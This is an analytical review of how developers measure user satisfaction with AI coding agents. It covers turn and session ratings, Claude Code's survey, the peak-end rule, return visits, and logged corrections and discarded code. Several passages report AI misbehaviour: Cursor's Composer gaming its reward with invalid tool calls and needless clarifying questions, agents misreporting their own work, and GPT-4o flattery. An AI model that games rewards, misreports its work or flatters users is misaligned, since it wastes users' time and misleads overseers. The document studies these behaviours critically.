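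The rubric covers habits that a rater of one reply would miss, and it is demanding. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems in 213 simulated scenarios, and none had pass rates above 50% for both accuracy and experience. AI models judged four of the measures, including progress and conciseness, and agreed closely with human experts, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.85. Clear criteria evidently make judgements more consistent.

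Consistent judgements can still be poor predictions of what a user thinks. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,474 ratings of individual turns by the users themselves, 90 people planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. General-purpose AI judges' scores correlated only weakly with the users' own, at 0.13 to 0.21. A judge with a rubric for the task did slightly worse than one without, at 0.16 against 0.19. Giving the judge a summary of the user's earlier ratings and complaints raised the correlation to 0.36, but reusing a score from the same user's history achieved 0.33. Much of what the generic judges lacked was information about the particular user.

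Developers can also estimate from human choices how heavily to penalise each kind of burden. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, did this for agents that book rides. People first completed 58 tasks in the agent's role, which gave a normal number of messages and tool calls for each task. Other people then compared pairs of transcripts in which both agents had succeeded, and chose the more efficient one. Han and colleagues fitted the choices with a cost of the form

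C = a × (extra tool calls) + b × (extra messages to the user)

and found that b was about twice a. On new tasks, the formula predicted 78.7% of choices overall and 90.6% where the number of messages differed. Where only the tool calls differed, it did no better than chance. Han and colleagues point out that an extra tool call can be a useful check. Another possible reason is that someone reading a finished transcript doesn't have to wait while the tool runs.

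A developer could subtract such a penalty from the score of any reply that prolongs the conversation unnecessarily. But the size of the penalty would reflect what transcript readers find wasteful, which may differ from what users find wasteful.

### Letting users rate during the task

Collecting ratings from users in the middle of their own work removes the most obvious bias, because the rater now bears the burden of the session. These users also know what came before and are already tired if the session has been tiring, so their ratings come closest to what Kahneman and colleagues had in mind. In Scale AI's app, a user's choice can also affect the rest of the conversation, because the interface encourages users to switch to the model they chose.

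A side-by-side comparison makes the user read two answers, which hides the time saved by a short one. Rating a single answer avoids this problem but gives up the controlled comparison. The GPT-4o update also showed that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward flattery. Rating takes time, too. Kahneman and colleagues cite studies in which reporting feelings throughout an experience had little or no effect on how people later judged it, but those people were watching films, holding a hand in cold water or undergoing a medical procedure. A programmer would have to stop working to answer. Asking about only a few randomly chosen turns keeps this burden small.

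### Rating turns or whole conversations

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods to test whether ratings of turns or of whole conversations are better at telling assistants apart. The chatbots they used are now long out of date. Paid workers chatted with a bot for six turns while playing a character. In one method, they saw two possible replies at each turn, one from each of two bots, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. In another, they read two finished conversations and picked the bot they would rather talk to for a long time. Two more methods used ratings from workers who chatted with a single bot, marking each reply as they went and giving an overall score from 1 to 5 at the end. The fifth method used conversations that the bots had held with themselves.

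The researchers compared the bot they expected to be the best with three others: the same bot without a minimum reply length, a much smaller bot, and a bot without special training on conversations. The table shows how often the expected winner won on questions about overall preference.

| Opponent | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Marking single replies | Scoring single conversations |
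|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot, shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller bot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Bot without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing between replies worked best in comparisons with the bot that had no conversation training, whose replies often made little sense in context. It detected no advantage over the smaller bot, a comparison in which judging whole conversations worked slightly better. The 93% is also somewhat inflated because it counts a conversation as won by whichever bot won more of its turns after the first. Over all individual turns, the figure was 80%.

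Two details weaken the defenders' case. Comparing two bots on one question took an average of 5.7 hours of work when workers chose reply by reply and 6.0 hours when they read whole conversations, so choosing by reply saved little time, although it would probably save more in longer sessions. Workers who read whole conversations also favoured the bot with longer replies at least as strongly as those who chose reply by reply, though six turns of small talk may be too few for anyone to tire of long replies.

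Scores for whole conversations also had problems. They followed the later turns more closely than the earlier ones, and they varied more than the other measures when Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis on separate batches of ratings.

The more recent *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) compared three agents that search the web and write reports. Seventeen people submitted 176 questions, chose between two agents' reports and voted on the individual steps that led to them. The agent whose reports ranked first had the lowest approval for its steps, 74.7% compared with about 90% for the other two. The researchers attributed this to the agent's brief and abstract descriptions of its steps. People may have been rating how well they could follow a step rather than how much it contributed to the report. With only three agents and low agreement between raters, the reversal could also be partly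 chance, but it is a reason not to assume that good ratings for the parts add up to a good rating for the whole.

### Costs that arrive in later turns

None of these repairs lets a rater see a response's later consequences. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example includes cancelled orders without asking or telling the user. The user, pleased to have a working file so quickly, rates the reply +2. Six turns later the accountant's totals don't match, and the agent explains clearly that the file has contained cancelled orders from the start. The user has just lost half an hour and rates this explanation −5.

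If the ratings reflect how the user felt, their sum is correct, as the theory of Kahneman and colleagues requires. But they penalize the reply that explained the problem instead of the one that guessed. An assistant trained on these two ratings would become more likely to guess without asking and less likely to explain what had gone wrong.

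## The case for asking users to rate the whole session

A single rating at the end of the session would avoid this particular mistake. The half hour lost over the cancelled orders would lower the score for the whole session, including both the guess and the explanation. The user's early pleasure at getting a file quickly would no longer be enough to reward guessing.

The main argument for asking the user is that nobody else knows what the session was for. Suppose two developers go through the same twelve turns and end up with the same download button, which works but has untidy code behind it. One needs it for a demonstration tomorrow and will then throw it away, while the other will have to maintain it for years. The transcripts are identical, but the session was worth much more to the first developer. Similarly, a ten-minute wait matters little to someone answering email and a lot to someone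 with a customer on the phone. Wang and colleagues found that general-purpose AI judges are poor at guessing users' ratings even of single turns.

With a session rating, the developer also doesn't have to decide how to weigh minutes of checking against a working button, or permission requests against mistakes. Han and colleagues estimated one such tradeoff, between messages and tool calls, from the choices of people who read finished transcripts. Users who rate their own sessions apply their own weights without having to state them. They can also consider things nobody thought to measure, such as a condescending tone, and they can forgive a dozen interruptions if the agent fixed a bug that had bothered them for a month.

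Finally, people decide whether to use an assistant again based on what they remember. If the developer wants to know what drives that decision, a rating given after the session is a better guide than any sum of ratings of single moments.

### The survey in Claude Code

Claude Code sometimes shows its users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed the possible answers as 1, 2, 3 and dismiss. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the answer, including a dismissal, and collects none of the conversation or code with it.

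After the rating, some users see a separate request to share the transcript. If they agree, Claude Code uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any helper agents and the session's log file. It first removes text that matches known patterns of access keys, but it uploads source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps the material for up to six months. Users can decline once or permanently, and users in organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data never see the request.

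The same documentation calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric" and rules out training models on the answers, or on transcripts that users share after rating. People on consumer plans can separately allow Anthropic to train on their sessions, and answering the survey does not change that setting. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company does not train on commercial customers' conversations by default, but may do so when a user gives feedback with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic can therefore train on a commercial customer's rating of one response, but not on the same customer's answer to the session survey.

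Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described the survey more casually in a November 2025 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by the news reader frontpage. Cherny wrote that the team did not train on the answers, which were "just for vibes", to make sure people were having a good experience.

A product measure can still influence how an assistant behaves. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update partly because users in the A/B test had responded well. If a company releases whichever of two versions has the higher average session rating, it selects for whatever raises session ratings. This influences behavior much less than training on ratings does, because each comparison only decides between two finished versions, while training adjusts a model many thousands of times.

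### How many sessions a survey needs

According to a late November 2026 version of Anthropic's settings reference for Claude Code, each eligible session has a fixed probability of showing the question. Anthropic normally sets this probability remotely, but users can replace it with their own value. For customers who use Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the built-in value is 0.005, or one eligible session in 200. At that rate, someone with ten eligible sessions a day would see the question about once every 20 working days.

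Such a low rate keeps the burden on users small but makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose ratings on a three-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, and a developer wants to detect a difference of 0.05 points between two versions of an assistant. With the same error rates as before, the number of answers needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² / 0.05² ≈ 3,100

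If one user in five answers, a survey rate of 0.005 produces one answer per 1,000 eligible sessions, so each version needs about 3.1 million sessions. The standard deviation and the response rate are assumptions. A company can temporarily raise the survey rate when it has something to test. Differences between sessions in difficulty, purpose and the user's mood add noise to the ratings.

### Who answers, and when

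People who feel strongly are more likely to answer. One participant in the discussion on frontpage, who had worked in market research for seven years, wrote that customer reviews lean towards the extremes and that a bad experience is more likely to prompt one than a good experience. The participant found such reviews useful for discovering specific problems but considered it a fool's errand to treat their average as the typical customer's experience. An invented example shows how large the distortion could be:

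| Rating the user would give | Share of all sessions | Chance of answering | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best) | 70% | 5% | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 7% |
| 1 (worst) | 10% | 15% | 28% |

The true average is 2.6, but the average of the answers is about 2.4, and almost none of the answers come from middling sessions. Many sessions with dozens of small problems and a decent result are probably middling. A comparison between two versions is less affected, because both averages are distorted in a similar way, unless the new version also changes who answers.

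Privacy also affects who answers. Key Discussions' blog post *Don't even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* advised readers to ignore the question, fearing that even a dismissal would count as feedback and let Anthropic train on the session. Anthropic's documentation contradicts this, but the blogger reported that after a dismissal Claude Code briefly displayed a message of thanks for helping to improve Anthropic's models. In the Hacker News discussion, a developer said their employer had approved Claude Code only on condition that nobody ever sent feedback. The question then appeared while the developer was typing, and a digit meant for the next prompt could register as a rating. Anthropic later fixed a fault of this kind. Cautious employers may well have different kinds of projects from others, so their developers' silence could bias the results, and accidental ratings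 add noise.

According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a company that uses Claude Code and collects its own usage data can log each time the survey appears, whether the user responds and what the user chooses. The company can then calculate a response rate, though it won't know how the other users would have answered. The same data can include users' decisions on permission requests, so the company could check whether sessions with many rejected requests get lower ratings.

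The question is about how Claude "is doing", and it can appear while the work is still going on. The short guide *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* describes it popping up "mid-flow". An answer given then covers only the session so far. If the developer with the download button were asked after the third turn, they would answer before seeing the wrong dates or the forbidden library. Some users in 2025 saw the question at the start of a session, which Cherny called a bug that the team had just fixed. A user who gives up and closes the program before the question appears leaves no rating.

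Answering takes a few seconds, and the survey appears in only one session in 200, so it takes very little time on average. Users still objected to the interruption. In the Hacker News discussion of a complaint titled "Please stop asking me to provide feedback", one participant reported seeing the question four times in a day, although Cherny said it should appear no more than once every few days. Users can switch the survey off with a single setting. Those who do are presumably the ones who mind interruptions most, so the survey misses the people most likely to be bothered by an agent that interrupts too often. Irritation can also distort the ratings of those who do answer. Another participant said a different company's monitoring tool had covered the screen with feedback requests several times within minutes during an emergency. The participant responded with critical feedback about the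 requests themselves.

Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a gentler design in the same product, surveys that employers on the Enterprise plan can run themselves. Each survey takes about 90 seconds and appears to each person only once, at a natural break and never during a running task. The standard questions cover the most valuable thing the person has recently done with Claude and how Claude changed the time it took. The answers give more direct information about lost time than an overall score does. But the first question steers people towards their successes, and administrators can export the answers with each person's email address, so employees may be less frank about a tool their employer has paid for.

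### Whose verdict counts

A session rating measures remembered utility, which is how good the session seems to the user in retrospect. If that conflicts with total utility, the sum of how good each moment was, the developer has to decide which one to improve. Better sampling would not settle that choice.

One practical argument for relying on memory is that once a session is over, people have only their memory of it to help them decide what to do next, such as whether to use the agent again, give it a larger task or warn a colleague about it. An assistant that improved every moment but left people with a bad memory would soon have few users to benefit.

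A better argument is that looking back lets people decide what mattered. In the example with made-up scores, the minute when the forbidden library turned up counted −6 and the forty minutes of routine work counted −40. Afterwards, the developer may insist that the library was by far the worst part of the session, because an agent that ignores one instruction may have ignored others, and all of its work now needs a closer check. The developer did not know this during that minute. Adding up the scores for each moment leaves the −6 unchanged, but a developer who rates the whole session afterwards can revise it. Kahneman's later emphasis on people's satisfaction with their life story supports giving weight to such revisions.

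The main objection is that people judging from memory can prefer more suffering to less. In a well-known experiment, most people chose to repeat a longer painful experience over a shorter one because the longer one ended less painfully. Users could judge coding sessions the same way if their memories followed the peak-end rule strictly. Suppose a session consists of 30 minutes at −2 and a final minute at −6, when the agent's work fails. The total is −66, and the average of peak and end is −6. Now add five minutes at −1, in which the user reads a polite account of what went wrong and learns nothing new. The total falls to −71, but the average of peak and end rises to −3.5, so the user would rate the longer session higher.

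This preference is hard to defend as the user's own weighting of what mattered. The agent's developer could separate the two cases by showing users what their ratings left out. If users learn that the agent kept them busy for an extra half hour and still stand by their rating, they probably consider the time unimportant. If they lower the rating, they had forgotten the time or never noticed it. The developer with the forbidden library would probably stand by the harsh rating, while few people would defend five useless minutes once they saw them listed. A survey could therefore show the session's length and the number of interruptions before asking for a rating. Users would still apply their own priorities, and forgetting would affect their ratings less, although some might give prominent numbers too much weight.

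### Prolonging a medical procedure to improve the memory of it

Doctors face a similar choice about pain. In a randomised trial, doctors extended some patients' colonoscopies by a short period in which the tip of the instrument stayed still. These patients felt less pain at the end, remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, and were more likely to return for another one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) examines whether it would be ethical for doctors to prolong procedures deliberately for this effect.

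There is a good case for the practice. Patients who come back for screening are more likely to have diseases found early, when treatment works better and costs less. The practice can add as little as two minutes, so it hardly reduces the number of patients a clinic can see. Armitage also expects the largest gains among groups who currently attend least. The practice therefore appears to satisfy two standard principles of medical ethics, beneficence (acting for the patient's benefit) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly).

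Adding the extra period raises a problem of consent, because patients in the trial did not know about it, and nobody has tested whether the effect persists when patients are told. Doctors do not have to explain everything, and they routinely tell patients not to eat before surgery without saying why. But Armitage argues that how much doctors explain should depend on how much the decision is likely to matter to the patient, and most patients would care about extra pain that brings no immediate medical benefit. The practice is also not a "nudge", which steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise, because patients cannot refuse extra minutes they don't know about.

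Secrecy also makes it hard to show that the benefit outweighs the harm. Only the patient can report how bad the extra minutes are, and asking would reveal what the doctor is doing. A doctor might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a foreseen bad effect under four conditions. Armitage finds that the practice fails two of them. The doctor must not intend the harm, even as a means, but here the extra discomfort is the means of improving the memory. The good effect must also be impossible to achieve without the harm, but many patients return anyway, and there are other ways to encourage patients to return.

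The argument for prolonging the procedure rests on the patient's better chance of finding cancer early by coming back, not on the value of a pleasant memory in itself. A coding agent that adds a soothing final message to get a better rating has no comparable justification, because a user's return to the product mainly benefits the company. If the message helps the user check the work, that justifies including it, and the developer could openly explain why it is there.

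Armitage's analysis also suggests a better option. Doctors can improve the memory by reducing the worst pain, for example with stronger pain relief, and a recent meta-analysis suggested that the peak affects memory more than the end does. Armitage leaves the ethics of this approach for later work, but it does not require anyone to suffer longer. Likewise, preventing the agent from installing the forbidden library would improve both the session and the user's memory of it. The same change often improves both, but some changes, such as cutting routine reading, would improve the session and might hardly affect the rating.

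### Return visits

Some developers measure whether users come back instead of surveying them. This takes none of the users' time, includes everyone who tried the product, and shows how people choose to spend their own time. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, the company's account of training models for AI companions, role-play and interactive fiction, calls coming back tomorrow "the ultimate vote". Kaon found that models that did well in comparisons of single replies were often no better, or even worse, at keeping users over the following days.

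The company then added three behavioural signals to training: how long people spent reading, whether they continued the conversation and whether they returned. In a representative experiment, the share of new users still returning after seven days rose by 14.6%, with a margin of error of 3.9 points, and time spent chatting rose by 22.5%. This shows that developers can train for return visits, but not that users were better off, because training had rewarded much the same behaviour that the experiment measured. Kaon knew that a model could hold people's attention with padding or excessive empathy, so it rewarded time only when a reply met a separate quality standard, and it withdrew changes when conversations grew longer but fewer people came back.

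For a coding agent, 22.5% more time in conversation would probably be a bad sign. Kaon describes ratings of single replies as adequate for assistants where the user asks, gets an answer and leaves. The number of visits is also ambiguous for coding agents, because a developer who returns three times to fix a broken download button produces more visits than one whose button worked the first time.

People also return out of habit, or because they have no alternative. The developer whose employer had approved Claude Code under strict conditions said that the legal and security review had taken ages. A developer in that position is unlikely to switch to a rival over a few wasted minutes a day, and may not be allowed to. Another participant in the frontpage discussion had received a customer loyalty survey from the only internet provider available at their address. Anthropic's surveys for employers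 include a standard question about what would break or slow down first if the team lost access to Claude. The answers are similarly ambiguous, since a long one could mean that Claude is very useful or that the team has forgotten how to work without it.

As with the colonoscopy, the value of a return visit depends on what the person gains by coming back. Regular screening has a known medical benefit, whatever the patient remembers. With an AI assistant, the developer has to establish the benefit separately, and the GPT-4o update showed that people may return more often to an assistant that flatters them. A developer could learn more from people who have several assistants available and choose one for each new task, because habit and lack of alternatives would influence their choices less. But these people would still be choosing from memory, so a wasted half hour that doesn't affect their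 ratings may not affect their choice either.

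## The case for counting corrections, interruptions and discarded work

A company can look at what users do during the session instead of relying on their memories. In the download button example, the log contains the complaint about the dates, the repeated rule about new libraries and the removal of the forbidden library. Each entry was recorded when something went wrong, so it doesn't depend on what the user remembers an hour later.

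A company can also count these signals in every session it is allowed to record, without taking any of the users' time, whereas a survey gets answers from perhaps one session in 1,000. Politeness hardly affects the counts, because a user who tells the agent to undo an edit wants it undone. A correction usually comes soon after the response that caused it, so it is easier to trace to a particular behaviour than a score for the whole session.

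### Pushback and discarded code in real sessions

*SWE-chat* collects sessions from programmers who have installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. The tool links each session to the user's commits, the versions of the code the user chose to save. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from 589 users.

The researchers had a language model read each prompt along with the conversation before it and count the prompt as pushback if it redirected the agent or supplied missing information. In Claude Code sessions, 45.7% of prompts contained pushback. Users also interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns, which brings the total to about half. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

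On 100 prompts that people had already labelled, the model was right about whether there was pushback 79% of the time. If it errs equally often in both directions and the true pushback rate is p, the measured rate is

0.79p + 0.21(1 − p) = 0.21 + 0.58p

A measured 45.7% then corresponds to a true rate of about 43%, so the headline figure hardly changes. The effect on comparisons between two versions of an agent is larger. If the true rates differ by 10 points, the measured rates differ by only 5.8, and the company needs about three times as many prompts to detect the difference.

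To measure discarded work, the researchers replayed every edit the agents made and followed each line to the commit. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived. Agents rewrote about 8% themselves, and users deleted about 30%. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form.

In the first release of the data, from April 2026, only 44.3% of the lines survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. It grew from 205 to 707 projects, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

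A high survival rate can also mean that users aren't checking. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where user and agent both contributed. But the code that agents wrote almost alone introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line.

### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined why users push back. They analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an early version of SWE-chat. A language model read whole sessions and picked out episodes where the agent departed from the user's instructions or intentions and the user objected. In a second pass, the model rejected 46% of these episodes because the conversation did not support them. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and accepted 93% of that sample.

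| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the user had stated | 38% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes involved more than one problem. For example, an agent might break a rule and then report having followed it.

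Tang and colleagues traced 36% of the episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, as with the forbidden library. In 15%, the user's instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, and in 11% the agent acted before it had learned enough about the project. They attributed only 4% to the agent losing track of earlier parts of the conversation, which is Anthropic's explanation for why users have to repeat themselves. But researchers can seldom tell from a log why an agent ignored a rule, and Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the episodes.

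In 90.5% of the episodes, the user lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. At least among the problems that users noticed and mentioned, small burdens were far more common than serious damage, as critics of single-response ratings would expect.

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of episodes involved broken rules or misreported work. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour working code, which a test can check, over following a user's rules and reporting work honestly, which are harder to measure.

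How often users seem to object depends heavily on the definition. In terminal sessions, where the user types to the agent in a text window outside the code editor, Tang and colleagues found about one episode of objection per 20 user messages. Most of these sessions came from *SWE-chat*, which reported pushback in nearly half of all prompts. The rates differ partly because Tang and colleagues could count several messages about one problem as a single episode and dropped cases with weak evidence. A company can track either figure to see whether things are getting better, but neither directly measures how much trouble users have.

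### How often the costs recur

The session in the earlier example of a recap in every reply lasted 40 turns, but many real sessions are much shorter. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) counted the messages in 4,782 sessions of software engineers using JetBrains code editors. *Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 editor sessions that programmers published with their code. Many of these sessions probably also appear in Tang and colleagues' data.

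| Type of session | Number of sessions | User messages per session |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly terminal (*SWE-chat*) | almost 18,000 | average of 13 |
| Terminal (Tang and colleagues) | about 8,000 | median of 5; one in 20 has 59 or more |
| Editor (Tang and colleagues) | about 12,000 | median of 3; one in 20 has 25 or more |
| Editor (*Programming by Chat*) | 11,579 | average of 6.5 |
| Editor (Slinko and colleagues) | 4,782 | half have only 1; one in ten has 8 or more |

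A few very long sessions raise the averages above the medians. In half of the JetBrains sessions, the user sent only one message, so nothing could recur in a later turn. Only a third of the sessions had three or more user messages.

Long sessions still contain most of the messages. About two thirds of the sessions in the JetBrains sample have only one or two messages, and they account for about 4,000 of the roughly 14,000 messages. The remaining third of the sessions contain about 70% of the messages.

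Corrections may account for much of the extra length. In the ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues analysed, 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn retried an earlier request with feedback, compared with 27% of messages overall.

The number of messages also understates how often an agent can need the user's attention. In SWE-chat, a prompt led on average to almost nine tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. A user who approves actions by hand may have to answer several approval requests before writing the next message.

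Other users delegate a whole task and see only the result. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers can review and then merge or reject. GitHub's Copilot agent wrote them after someone assigned it a task. In 58% of cases, nobody asked the agent for further work. The rest had a median of two rounds of requests and a maximum of 25.

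Some agents' pull requests get much more human involvement than others before they are merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 364 merged pull requests from five agents and found no sign of feedback or changes from a reviewer in 79% of them. People got involved in 29 of the 49 from Copilot but only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

A pull request can still create work for developers when nobody gives the agent feedback. Among the merged pull requests where nobody had asked Copilot for more work, 38% contained additional commits by a developer who had finished or changed the work themselves.

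An agent can also repeat a mistake across attempts at the same task. One developer in the Copilot study asked the agent to use the term "File" instead of "FileObject", then closed the pull request and assigned the task again. Copilot made the same mistake in the second pull request. The developer put the right name in the task title, but Copilot repeated the mistake in the third, and the developer had to correct it again. The first pull request alone shows only one correction.

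The claim that small problems recur dozens of times in a session therefore holds best for people who steer an agent through long terminal sessions. It can also hold over a day or a week for someone who starts many short sessions, if the agent has the same habit in all of them, but then even a rating of a whole session captures only a small part of their total effect. It does not hold for the typical editor session, or for someone who hands over a task and reviews one result. The large public collections may exaggerate how common long sessions are, since they come from programmers who chose to publish their logs. The sessions JetBrains recorded during everyday work were shorter.

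### Training on users' reactions at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses behavioural signals to test its agents as well as to train them. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's response to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error message is a sign of dissatisfaction.

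Cursor uses these measures to compare versions of its software. In one experiment, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations made a negligible difference to quality, so the company did not adopt it.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on similar signals. Users work with the current version, and Cursor converts their reactions into rewards. It then trains the model on these rewards, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

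The speed keeps the data relevant. Reactions to an older version reflect mistakes the current one may no longer make, and training on them increases the risk of pushing a change too far. Cursor could count corrections from simulated users instead, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which saved time for anyone waiting. Cursor did not publish margins of error. The edit and follow-up measures also resemble the reactions that training rewarded, so they show that the method achieves its aim, but not whether users spent less time reading and checking.

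### Clarifying questions as a way to avoid penalties

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. At first, Cursor left responses with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A less obvious problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

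Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user doesn't, while a question earns 0. If the user keeps the edit with probability p, the expected reward for editing is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

For a risky edit with p = 0.4, this is −0.2, so the question is the better choice. If the answer doesn't help and p stays at 0.4, asking again is still better. The user has to keep answering, but the reward doesn't include the time this takes.

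Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But its reward function never made editing more attractive than asking further questions, and the share of responses with edits dropped steeply. The company noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but has not published the new formula.

One possible solution is to penalize the question and reward the question and the edit together. Suppose the penalty is 0.3. If the answer raises p to 0.9, the two turns score −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, which is better than editing at once. If p stays at 0.4, they score −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, which is worse. Composer would then learn to ask only when the answer is likely to help. But someone has to choose the penalty, and users' edits and complaints alone don't determine it.

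Cursor's signals will also change as agents work for longer. Users now usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since users would be judging a complete result. It would also be harder to tell which step a complaint was about. Cursor has noted that one failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward.

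### Learning from what a correction says

A count treats every correction alike, although the text often explains what the user wanted. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to use this information. In their example, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains that the answer should have been only yes or no. The researchers give the model the complaint in advance and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. The score for each word, or piece of a word, is

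A = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the probability of a word falls from 0.20 to 0.05, A is log(0.25), or about −1.39. Training then makes the model less likely to write that word in similar situations. The "yes" can keep a good score while the unwanted words after it get a bad one. In principle, the same method could discourage an unnecessary closing paragraph without affecting the rest of the reply.

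Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations, and the improvements were mostly modest. One small model's win rate on a standard test of helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. An even smaller model improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The study could not use about 6,000 other conversations in the collection because the user never sent a second message.

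Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the new versions. This worked well only after they removed poor examples, since some feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier requests. In a test where an AI judge imitated users' preferences, the gain was 23.4 percentage points with filtering and 2.5 without it. The filters relied on reward models, so most of the benefit depended on the kind of model that developers normally train on ratings.

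Other researchers combine many behavioural signals. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trained a model to predict 24 features of an agent's session and, where available, human feedback. When the model chose among eight attempts at a programming task, its choice succeeded 15.9 percentage points more often than a random one. This figure excludes tasks where reranking was not possible.

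### Reading, waiting and giving up

The most common kinds of user effort leave little trace in a log. If a user reads a forty-line plan and accepts it, the log shows no corrections. SWE-chat's nearest measure of mental effort is the number of characters users type per committed line, which excludes the time they spend reading or planning. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) makes a similar point about pull requests, which maintainers may inspect without leaving a comment.

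Timestamps help only a little, because a four-minute gap between a reply and the next message could mean that the user was reading carefully or had taken a break. SWE-chat leaves out idle periods of more than two minutes when it calculates session times, so it excludes some of the longest periods of reading along with the breaks.

This matters most when a company trains on the counts. Training can favour longer plans and reports if they prevent a few corrections, even when reading them takes more time than the corrections would have. Composer's clarifying questions had a similar effect, since they avoided penalties for edits but took up users' attention.

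A bad session can look good if the user gives up instead of correcting the agent. Sohail and colleagues found that developers closed 1,647 Copilot pull requests, 22% of the total, without merging them or asking the agent for any changes. Judged by the number of corrections, these look as good as the best pull requests. Some users also abandon a session before saving any code, and those logs never reach *SWE-chat*. An AI judge gave the sessions in the collection an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6. A company with access to all its sessions would at least know that those users had left.

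Users in ordinary chat often don't say when something has gone wrong. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failed conversations, and their reactions made the failure clearly visible in only 12%. The rest were mixed. The most frequent pattern was the "walkaway", where the conversation ended abruptly and without explanation.

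These figures probably exaggerate the problem for coding sessions. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user never had a chance to complain in a later one. Among conversations with several turns, half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that is almost inevitable when no user replies. Programmers also have more reason to report a failure than someone who asked a casual question, because they usually need the code to work.

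### Pushback as ordinary refinement

Not every correction means the agent did something wrong. SWE-chat's definition includes users who change their requirements, for example by deciding that they don't want tests after all. The pushback rate in SWE-chat was 74% for work on the visible parts of apps and websites, one of the highest for any topic. Agents may be worse at this kind of work, but people also often need to see a layout before they know what they want.

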